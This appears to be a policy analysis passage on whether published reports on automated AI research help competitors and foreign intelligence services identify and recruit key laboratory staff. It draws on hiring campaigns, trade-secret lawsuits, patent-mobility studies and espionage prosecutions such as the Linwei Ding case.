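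A more serious doubt is whether the report points to the right team, since a large gain may only mean that the work was routine. Let *p* be the probability that the team with the largest gain also has the know-how. A rival that relied entirely on the report would reach 20 × *p* holders of the know-how on average, compared with 5 if it ignored the report. Relying on the report therefore helps only if *p* is above a quarter, the chance of picking the right team out of four at random. If *p* is a half, the rival would reach 10 holders on average, twice as many as without the report.

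There is some reason to think *p* is low for the secrets that rivals want most. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that companies place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who know how to direct automated research. Their skills include judging which ideas to pursue and running enormous experiments, and a figure for how fast a team's work now goes is weak evidence of either. A rival that correctly crossed off the team with the largest gain would have 75 names left and would reach 6.7 holders, so the report would still have helped it, but only by a third.

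The exception is a rival that wants to know how to automate research. The team with the largest gain is an obvious place for such a rival to look, so *p* could be close to 1. The factor of 4 therefore fits the theft of automation methods much better than that of training methods.

Rosters also go out of date. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on an earlier study's sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Many of those who stayed had moved from universities to companies, so a list from 2019 would usually have given the right country but often the wrong employer.

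Moves between companies matter more for a list of one laboratory's staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes top researchers who keep moving between the leading laboratories despite enormous pay. The o1 credits include an OpenAI co-founder who left to start Safe Superintelligence.

Suppose five of the 25 people the rival believes are in Tarnwell's key team have left, as has the same share of the other three teams. A rival that wants a current insider would reach 4 holders without the report and 16 with it. The risk falls, but the report still multiplies it by 4. If the rival only wants the know-how, the departures may not matter much, because people take what they know with them. A former employee might be easier to approach, although their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

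The third assumption is that one team holds everything. If the 25 holders were spread evenly over the four likely teams, a report that singled out one team would narrow the rival's search to 25 people, about six of them holders. Twenty approaches would still reach five holders, so the report would not have helped the rival. Singling out one team also helps less if the secret has several parts. A recipe for training a model may need one team's data, another's software and a third's experience of what goes wrong, and a rival that recruited only from the first team would get only part of it.

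Knowledge can also be more concentrated than the example assumes. If only three members of the key team understood the method, twenty approaches would reach, on average, 0.6 of them before the report and 2.4 afterwards, which is still a fourfold increase. But a list of core contributors might then help the rival more than the report, because the rival could use it to identify those three, while the report would only narrow the search to the team of 25.

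A competent recruiter also wouldn't pick names at random. One who used papers and contacts to choose well might already find ten holders in twenty approaches, and the report could then at most double that number. Most of these corrections lower the factor, so 4 is best treated as a high estimate for a company like Tarnwell. The factor could be higher at other companies. If public sources had narrowed the field only to ten teams, a report that identified the right one would multiply the number of holders found by 10.

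The factor also differs between rivals. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the people and organisations behind the main language models, calls the network of people across the leading laboratories "small and dense". OpenAI is at its centre, with more arrivals and more departures than any other organisation. A competitor in that network probably employs former Tarnwell staff who can say which team matters, so for that competitor the factor is close to 1. A foreign laboratory with no such contacts would learn much more from the report, and so might an intelligence service that is experienced in recruitment but understands little about AI research.

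## Recruitment by competitors

Competitors recruit more openly than spies do, so journalists and economists can often trace whom they approached and who moved. The evidence leaves little doubt that well-known AI researchers attract offers, some enormous. It is much harder to tell whether new information about a team, such as a figure in an automation report, would change who gets the offers.

### Meta's campaign in 2025

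By June 2025, Meta was hiring for a new laboratory that would try to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did much of the recruiting himself. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers*, reports that the company planned a team of 50 people and that Zuckerberg invited researchers from other companies to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe to discuss offers.

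Mark Zuckerberg seems to have found the researchers he wanted to recruit largely through public information. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, he went through AI research papers and listed the most-cited authors. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's AI hiring spree* describes a typical first contact as an unexpected email or WhatsApp message that mentioned the person's work history and asked for a 15-minute chat. Dozens of researchers at Google alone received one. Meta did this without the reports on research automation from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came out more than a year later.

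A recruiting list based on citations misses good engineers who publish little. If an automation report ever changed a competitor's list, it would most likely add these engineers. But a competitor can also learn their names by hiring someone who has worked with them. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on a single Friday in June, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team. A former team lead knows which colleagues did the best work, which the percentages in an automation report can't show.

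The best-known figure from the campaign, a $100 million signing bonus, comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said on a podcast that Meta had offered this to his staff, Fortune reported. His figure needs some caution because he was trying to keep those people and had not made the offers himself. According to the Wall Street Journal's report *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*, Meta made offers to dozens of OpenAI researchers, but not everyone on its list got $100 million. The investor Deedy Das gave a lower figure, also second-hand, of more than $10 million a year for candidates from big AI laboratories.

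Das also said that several researchers had chosen jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic over Meta, according to Fortune. OpenAI responded to Meta's offers with large pay packages of its own. Being on the list could therefore earn a researcher a lot of money even if they never changed jobs.

Counting the people who did move is hard, partly because Meta later gave the name Meta Superintelligence Labs to its whole AI division, which employs thousands. The group Zuckerberg had been recruiting for became the much smaller TBD Lab. In late August 2025, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge, for *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, that only one active member of that lab had left, less than a month after joining. Two other people whom the press had counted as departures never started work there. Retention may have been harder than this suggests. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence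 hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Shengjia Zhao, another of the four from OpenAI, had threatened to go back.

### Moves in 2026

Companies continued to compete for well-known researchers. Apple lost at least four more AI researchers in the weeks before the end of January, two of them to Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026). In August, Luke Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, having returned to OpenAI earlier in the year after leaving it for the startup Thinking Machines Lab (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

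Meta also lost people. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry, was leaving in September. He had come from Thinking Machines and delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models. Meta hired a team from the startup Virtue AI, but the arrangement lasted only months. A company spokesperson told Gold (2026), for *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that it "didn’t work out as planned".

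So even an enormous offer may buy only a year or two of someone's work, although the new employer keeps whatever it learned. These cases also overrepresent famous people, because their moves make the news. If a recruiter hired an unknown engineer because of a team-level figure, probably nobody outside the two companies would hear about it. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that such hiring doesn't happen.

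### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

An employer can sue a competitor that hires its staff, but winning can be difficult. In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

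xAI tried again with an amended complaint. On 15 June, Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate trade secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She dismissed the case with prejudice, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, which means that xAI cannot file the same claims again. It could only appeal, and there seem to be no reports that it has. xAI has also sued a former engineer directly.

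Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). So if a competitor read in an automation report that one of Corvane's teams had become four times faster, it could apparently invite the team's members to interviews and ask what they had been working on. The duty to hold back secrets would fall mostly on the candidates. If a candidate revealed a secret, Corvane would still have to show that the competitor had used it. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects proving use to be one of the hardest questions in such cases, and the court never reached it. These are two rulings by one trial judge, though, and a company with direct evidence that a rival had asked for files might do much better.

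### Whether visibility itself leads to offers

Meta's list does not show how a disclosure would affect recruitment, because a citation count reflects both a researcher's ability and how many people have noticed it. An automation report can only change what people notice. The most useful studies are therefore those in which a researcher's visibility changes while their ability stays the same.

In *Reveal or Conceal?*, Wu (2023) matched more than 40,000 LinkedIn profiles of people with computer science doctorates to their conference papers and patent applications. About a quarter of the papers from industry had a matching patent application, which tends to indicate a more valuable result. The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months. Until then, the author's employer knows about the application, but other employers see only the paper.

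At companies outside a top group of six (Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple), researchers with a new paper but no matching patent application were 27% more likely to change employers within a year than similar colleagues without a paper. The increase was 3.5 percentage points, from roughly 13% to 16.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, since people who publish may also be better researchers.

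The hidden applications allow a better test. While the applications were secret, researchers who had filed them moved less often than those who had only a paper, presumably because their employers knew what these researchers were worth and paid to keep them. After the applications became public, they moved more often. Looking three years out, Wu found that their mobility rate was 1.8 percentage points (13%) higher than that of researchers with only a paper, and that they were 1.3 points (35%) more likely to move to one of the six top companies.

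The inventions were the same before and after publication, so the reversal is good evidence that visibility itself matters. However, Wu did not assign the patents at random, and the inventors may have stayed at first for another reason, such as wanting to finish a project. Wu considers whether people stay to make sure they get credit, but notes that American law requires an application to name every inventor anyway.

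The effect is not large, since an extra 1.8 percentage points in a team of 25 is about half a departure. An automation report might have less effect, because it gives a figure for the whole team and does not show which member deserves the credit. But competitors in 2026 pursue AI researchers much more aggressively than most employers in Wu's data did, so the same visibility may now lead to more offers.

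Studies of patents that the patent office has *granted* seem to contradict Wu. *The Effect of Patent Protection on Inventor Mobility* covers applications from 2001 to 2012. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants do not choose their examiner, so the study could compare inventors who got a patent partly through luck with those who did not. One additional patent made early-career inventors 23% less likely to change employers. In *The Returns to Recognition*, Chien, Farre-Mensa and Grennan applied the same method to 1.5 million first-time inventors and found that a patent made them 21% more likely to stay. But a patent also raised the share who founded a startup with venture capital from 2.8% to about 3.8%, and inventors who did move were more likely to go to a prestigious company.

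This method separates luck from ability better than Wu's, but a granted patent both advertises the inventor and gives the employer a legal right to the invention, which the inventor then cannot use elsewhere without permission. That right may keep inventors from leaving even when the publicity brings them offers. An automation report would advertise a team without tying anyone to the company, so Wu's result is probably the better guide.

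The evidence on open-source work is weaker. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 30% of about 2,000 respondents said their involvement in open source had been very important to getting their current job, and another 22% said it had been somewhat important. These are self-reports, and a skilled programmer might have got the job anyway. Cause and effect can also run the other way. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites research showing that contributors do more visible work when they are about to look for a job.

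### Why companies both hide and advertise their staff

Some employers behave as if publicity could lead their staff to leave. In *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of a 2004 Texas court ruling that an employee's idea for a software program belonged to his company, even though he said he had developed it in his own time. The ruling strengthened employers' claims in much of the United States, but nine states had laws that protected such inventions, so inventors there served as a comparison group. Among more than 183,000 inventors, those the ruling affected became 16% less likely to change employers within five years.

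Their companies also became quicker to reveal inventions. When the companies asked the patent office for early publication, they asked sooner than before, though no more often. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that companies had been holding back news of successful work partly because it might help their inventors leave. The study tests how companies respond to the risk of departures, not how many departures publicity causes.

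Managers sometimes avoid drawing attention to their best workers even within their own company, and a manager whose pay depends on the team's results has an obvious reason to do so. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022) reports that three-quarters of managers at one large firm admitted to hoarding workers, and that hoarding deterred their staff from applying for other jobs in the firm.

But a company that never mentions its people also finds it harder to attract new ones. *Let them go?* looked at American law firms between 2004 and 2013. When more of a firm's staff left for promotions at high-status competitors, the firm's prestige rose, apparently because future recruits saw it as a good place to start a career. An AI company might benefit in the same way from a reputation for training people whom competitors want to hire.

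Ithai Stern points out in INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You Making Your Employees Attractive to Competitors?* that publicity can also bring in money and partners. But in a study of pharmaceutical and communications equipment companies, he and Sharon James found that companies that announced more early-stage research also had more top executives leave voluntarily. The finding concerns executives, not researchers, and it is only an association. Promising companies might both make more announcements and have managers whom others want to hire. Stern suggests that the people who handle publicity and those who handle staff weigh the benefits and risks together.

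These mixed motives should make a regulator a little wary when a company objects that team-level figures in automation reports would expose its staff. The company may be right, but it also saves money if competitors don't know whom to make offers to. The objection is more convincing from a company that already avoids publicizing its staff than from one that names its core contributors in technical reports.

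### Who gains when a researcher leaves

The old employer has paid for years of experiments, including the failed ones, and a competitor that hires the researcher may get much of the benefit for the price of a salary. If this happened often enough, companies might spend less on research that their staff could take elsewhere. The researcher usually gains, and colleagues who stay may also gain if the employer raises their pay to keep them.

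Other people may benefit too. Wu estimates that if companies' patent applications became public at the same time as the matching papers, able researchers would reach the most productive employers sooner and computer scientists would produce about 5% more innovation. Ideas also spread faster when companies disclose them earlier. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied an American law that made patents public about a year and a half earlier. American patents then received more citations, and sooner, compared with twin European patents that the law did not cover.

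Faster progress is less clearly good in AI. The 5% estimate covers papers and patents, and does not count any harm from a dangerous method spreading or from a race between laboratories. Still, when a researcher moves lawfully from one American company to another, others gain much of what the old employer loses. Hiding the researcher's work can reduce their pay without making anyone safer. The case for withholding team-level figures is therefore much stronger when the recruiter is a hostile state or uses threats instead of money.

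### Whether automation makes one researcher worth more

How much a rival gains by hiring a researcher depends on which work people still do once AI does the rest. Suppose one researcher at Corvane chooses experiments that succeed 30% of the time, and a colleague's succeed 20% of the time. If each can run ten experiments a year, the first has three successes and the second has two. If agents run two hundred a year for each of them, the first has sixty and the second has forty. Their judgement hasn't changed, but the difference between them has grown from one success a year to twenty.

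The numbers are invented, and they hold only if Corvane has enough computing power for all those experiments. If it doesn't, it has a reason to give the better researcher a larger share, which widens the gap further. Chan and colleagues expect this effect to last until automation is complete. But once AI chooses experiments as well as the better researcher does, Corvane loses little when either researcher leaves.

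Hiring in 2026 fits the first stage only loosely. Companies still pursue people like Metz now that agents do a good deal of the research, but they also competed for such people before agents could do much. Companies rarely reveal what they pay an individual, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether pay for top researchers has risen or fallen since Meta's campaign.

Automation might also leave the most important knowledge with fewer people. Each would be harder to replace, but a rival would not necessarily find it easier to recruit one of them. In the Tarnwell example, a rival that knew the right team could approach 20 people with the know-how and had a 64% chance that at least one would cooperate. If automation shrank that group to five, each still with a 5% chance of agreeing, the rival could approach all of them and its chance would fall to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A company can also brief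 and support five people more easily than 25. However, the rival could offer each of the five far more money or put far more pressure on them, so the 5% estimate might be too low.

Some knowledge may move from people's heads into a company's systems. If agents watch over Corvane's training runs, much of what they need to rescue a failing run will be in their instructions, tools and logs. An engineer who resigns cannot lawfully take those with her, so a competitor that hires her gets less than it would have a few years earlier. But she may remember that a certain method works and roughly why, and the competitor's own agents could then write the code that once took a team months. Automation could therefore make a short idea more valuable to a competitor. Long procedures could become harder to get by hiring former employees, and the competitor would instead need someone who still has access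 to Corvane's systems and is willing to copy the files.

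## What prosecutions show about how people are chosen

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for almost a year while he looked for a new career in China. The evidence at his trial in January 2026 included his messages to a recruiter and a business partner, so we can trace how he met the people who hoped to profit from his knowledge. In other cases, intelligence officers went looking for experts. The useful questions in each case are how the two sides found each other and whether a report on automated AI research would have made a difference.

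### How Ding found his partners in China

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, and part of his job was to make graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently for AI. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial in person, described him in February 2026 as a mid-level engineer. His infrastructure work included linking thousands of chips to train one model, and he was not on a celebrated research team.

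In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. It is not clear who wrote first. The conversation lapsed until the following May, when Ding sent Li his résumé. Li then put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another employer worried that Google's engineers might not adapt to working elsewhere because Google had built so much of its own infrastructure.

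In April 2022 Li passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, chairman of the start-up Rongshu, which needed a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke in May, and in June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. The salary was less than a fiftieth of the $10 million a year Meta was reportedly offering some researchers in 2025.

Ding was doing an ordinary job search through a headhunter. He had approached several companies, and most of them turned him down. Even if Google had published a figure for its data-centre software team in 2022, Yuan would not have needed it to find Ding, because he was already one of the recruiter's candidates.

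A report might also have helped Ding as a credential. When he pitched his own company to investors in November 2023, he claimed on one slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of the size he had worked on. If Google had announced that AI had made its cluster software team four times faster, he could have quoted the figure as proof that his experience was valuable. People who worry about automation reports usually assume that the rival searches for the researcher, so they overlook researchers who promote themselves. The effect would probably have been small, though, because Google's name already impressed people, and an investment firm that turned down Rongshu had wanted more detail on how the technology worked, which a speed figure could not provide.

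Some buyers also let insiders find them through public advertisements, which can reach people the buyers have never heard of. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes a Russian broker that publicly advertises software exploits, which are ways of breaking into computer systems, and whose customers include the Russian government. Peter Williams, who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to the broker.

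### A year of copying

Ding began uploading files on 21 May 2022, the same month as his first call with Yuan. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's system for detecting data leaving its network. By May 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

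Prosecutors said in their closing argument that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If so, the investors' questions determined what he took. Those questions were about how to build the system, and published figures on a team's productivity would not have answered them.

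In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal library, and also asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. Judge Lin drew a similar distinction in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, where she did not see asking a recruit about past work as encouraging theft. But Ding still worked at Google and had been uploading its documents for three months.

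In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Yuan also asked Ding which "core people" he could bring into the team. An insider can answer that better than any published report, and may also know which colleagues are unhappy. Google's security staff later noticed that some of the files Ding had uploaded contained employee information, and worried that he might be planning to poach colleagues.

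Yuan and Ding failed to raise money, and Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. A month later he applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator in Beijing, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The incubator did not seek him out. Prosecutors alleged that he deceived it to get in by filming himself presenting Google's technology as his product and by setting up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president, who had never met him, to supply a reference. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

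Ding's contacts with state bodies came later. In autumn 2023 he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials of a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. By his account, the company was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme and wrote that his product would help China match the computing infrastructure of other countries.

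Ding was in China on 8 December when a Google investigator questioned him by video about some recent uploads. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office in California to make it look as though he was there. Ding said that he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone tipped Google off about Ding's presentation at a MiraclePlus investor event. Google locked his laptop, searched his network records and found a year of uploads.

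### The charges, the verdict and the partial acquittal

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* put the number of files at more than 500. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the number of files to more than 1,000 and the number of counts to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets.

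To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft of trade secrets would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for it. Ding argued that the charge should be dismissed because no foreign state had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law requires no such involvement, Courthouse News reported. An economic espionage charge is therefore weak evidence that an intelligence service chose the defendant, and counting such cases to measure foreign recruitment will probably overestimate it.

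At the trial, the defence argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that they were not really secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The indictment, however, describes access to the trade secrets as limited to staff whose jobs required it. If 160,000 people can open a document, a rival has little reason to find and recruit the team that wrote it, and a report that singled out that team would hardly matter. Finding the right team matters more when few people can open the files or when the knowledge is in people's heads.

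On 29 January 2026, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction anywhere on AI-related economic espionage charges. The jurors found that prosecutors had failed to prove 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The remaining fifteen were enough for a conviction in every category.

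In August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted on seven espionage counts, Chhabria acquitted him of them, mainly because of the order of events. Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence of dealings with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Chhabria wrote that by the end of 2023 the evidence merely suggested that Ding wanted to make money from the files.

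The seven theft convictions stand. Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported in June. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most, which Chhabria considered too low for the seriousness of the crime, according to Bloomberg Law as cited by Rosen (2026) in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*.

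Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) does not list Rongshu among the five.

The case is a poor guide to how much a rival can gain. Before the sentencing, Ding's lawyers pointed out that the judge had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). A large laboratory with its own chips and engineers might have gained a great deal from the same 14,000 pages, though it might also have turned Ding down, as Meituan did.

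### Talent-recruitment programmes

The Shanghai scheme Ding applied to was a talent-recruitment programme. These state-backed programmes offer money or posts to experts who bring skills or technology from abroad. Many governments try to attract scientists this way. China has run many such programmes at national, provincial and city level, and the Justice Department lists salaries, research funds and laboratory space among the rewards.

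Procedures vary between schemes. China's best-known national scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. A Chinese university, institute or company usually started the process by nominating someone it wanted to hire. It helped to prepare the application, which included a record of the person's work and a plan for what they would do in China. Officials and expert reviewers then chose among the applicants. Successful candidates signed a contract with the host institution or company that set out how much time they would spend in China and what they would produce. In return they received a salary, a one-off payment and often research money or help with housing. Entrepreneurs could apply through a separate route with a business plan.

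An automation report would be most useful to a host deciding whom to nominate. Suppose a Chinese institute read that one group at Corvane now leaves nearly all its experiments to AI agents. It might look up the group's members and invite one of them to apply, openly and quite possibly lawfully. On the entrepreneurs' route, applicants put themselves forward, so no host has to choose whom to nominate.

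Ding seems to have applied as an entrepreneur, since his application promoted his company's product. He prepared it seven months after his last upload in the main series, so the programme cannot have selected him for the theft. It may still have influenced him earlier, if knowing that public money was available made a start-up in China look more attractive.

Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, had a longer history with such programmes. Like Ding, he sought out people who would reward his knowledge, and he applied to the programmes repeatedly between about 2014 and 2022 while working for several American technology companies. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The Justice Department said he had transferred more than 3,600 files from one employer, including technology for detecting missile launches.

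Applying to or joining a talent programme is not theft, but some contracts are more troubling than others. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that some Thousand Talents contracts contained secrecy clauses or prevented participants from leaving without permission. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" programmes from federally funded research projects. Broadly, a programme is malign if a country such as China or Russia backs it and it has objectionable terms, such as the unauthorised transfer of intellectual property or a duty to recruit other researchers. A duty to recruit would give the host names from someone who knows the field from the inside.

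That law covers research grants, which most engineers at private AI companies do not depend on. Their main constraint is their employment contract. Ding's contract barred him from outside work in Google's line of business, so his job at Rongshu broke it whether or not he copied anything. His lawyer was right to tell the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime, but Ding committed a crime by taking the trade secrets.

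Prosecutors have sometimes treated a connection with China as the offence. They charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with fraud over his work in China. After a jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the judge concluded Hu had been caught in confusing rules and had made no definite attempt to deceive the government. A professor with an undeclared post in China is therefore not an example of how rivals choose insiders to recruit.

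### Officers who went looking for experts

The case of Yanjun Xu fits the concern about automation reports much better. Xu was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In November 2021, a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. A court later sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

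From 2013, Xu used false names to pursue aviation companies known as leaders in their field, and then looked for individuals who worked there. At GE Aviation, he wanted the technology for an engine fan made of composite materials, which no other company had been able to copy. In March 2017, a GE engineer was invited to give a talk at a university in China. When he went, his hosts paid his travel costs and a fee, and introduced him to Xu. In January 2018, Xu asked him for design information. By then GE was working with the FBI, and the engineer pretended to cooperate until April, when Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him and police arrested Xu there.

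An automation report could have helped an officer who worked in this order, from company to technology to person. Xu did not need one to know which technology was worth stealing, because composite fans are in service on large aircraft and any competitor could see that GE made them and others did not. AI research is harder to judge from outside, because a customer who uses a model cannot tell whether its maker leads because of better data, steadier training runs or a clever way of using agents. A team-level figure could give an officer part of that information, and this is probably the strongest argument that published reports would change whom a foreign service pursues.

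The same case also shows how much an officer may still not know about someone after choosing them. In February 2018 Xu asked the GE engineer for a list of the files on his work computer. Xu was evidently unsure what the engineer could open and relied on him to find out. If a report had led Xu to the wrong team, he might have learned of the mistake from the engineer's answer, but by then he would have spent almost a year on him.

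Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago as a student, worked for the same Jiangsu branch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) lists the arrest of an alleged illegal agent in Illinois, apparently Ji. He bought background reports on eight people from commercial websites and sent them to an intelligence officer in a file disguised as exam questions. Such reports can supply much of a target package, a file of details about a chosen person, such as home address, relatives and career. A jury convicted Ji in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to eight years.

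All eight were American citizens born in Taiwan or mainland China. They worked in science and technology or had recently retired, and seven had worked for defence contractors. Whoever drew up the list seems to have chosen people by employer and origin, perhaps expecting that a shared language or relatives in China would make an approach easier. People chosen this way can be harmed both by the approach and by employers' suspicion of anyone with a similar background. Choosing people by background also makes a team-level figure less important. If an officer will consider only six of Tarnwell's 100 most likely researchers, he can approach all six whether or not a report tells him which team they are in.

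The alleged targets in the 2025 case against Yuance Chen and Liren Lai had even less specialised knowledge. The Justice Department (2025) accused them of working for the Ministry of State Security without registering as foreign agents. According to the complaint, Lai sent Chen to a Navy recruitment centre in San Gabriel, California, where Chen obtained personal information about recruits and apparently passed it to an intelligence officer in China. Chen also allegedly contacted a Navy employee over social media and reported on that person to the ministry. Both men are presumed innocent.

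If the allegations are correct, the ministry was interested in people who had not yet started jobs with access to secrets. A service that can wait for years may prefer someone early in their career, who might be easier to influence than an established expert and could later move into a useful position. At Corvane, that would be an intern or a new graduate. A report on how fast each team worked in 2026 would do little to help the service choose one, because nobody knows which team an intern will have joined by 2030.

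### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent case at a leading AI laboratory, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. The criminal complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder in one of the company's conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television.

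He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and has not been convicted. The complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings. The engineer is a Saudi national, but his nationality is not evidence that a foreign government was behind them. He might have had a buyer, hoped to find one later, or acted for some reason unrelated to selling secrets. OpenAI, which dismissed him, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

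Since there may be no beneficiary, we cannot ask how the insider and the beneficiary found each other. The complaint gives some idea of how the engineer allegedly chose where to listen. It says he repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. An employee with that access can find out which groups meet, when and where, and would learn very little more from a published figure for a team or a kind of task.

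### What court records leave out

None of these cases involves an automation report, but this is weak evidence that such reports are harmless, because the detailed ones are too new to have led to a public case. Almost 22 months passed between Ding's first upload and his first indictment. At that pace, if a recruiter used OpenAI's November 2026 report to find an engineer who began copying files that month, the public would hear about it in September 2028.

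Court records also cover only people who were caught. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. His last day was to be 5 January, and he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google's investigator had closed the earlier inquiry. If the tip about his presentation had arrived two weeks later, he might have left the country before anyone looked at his older uploads, and there might have been no trial. He gave himself away by advertising in public, which a covert recruit has good reason to avoid.

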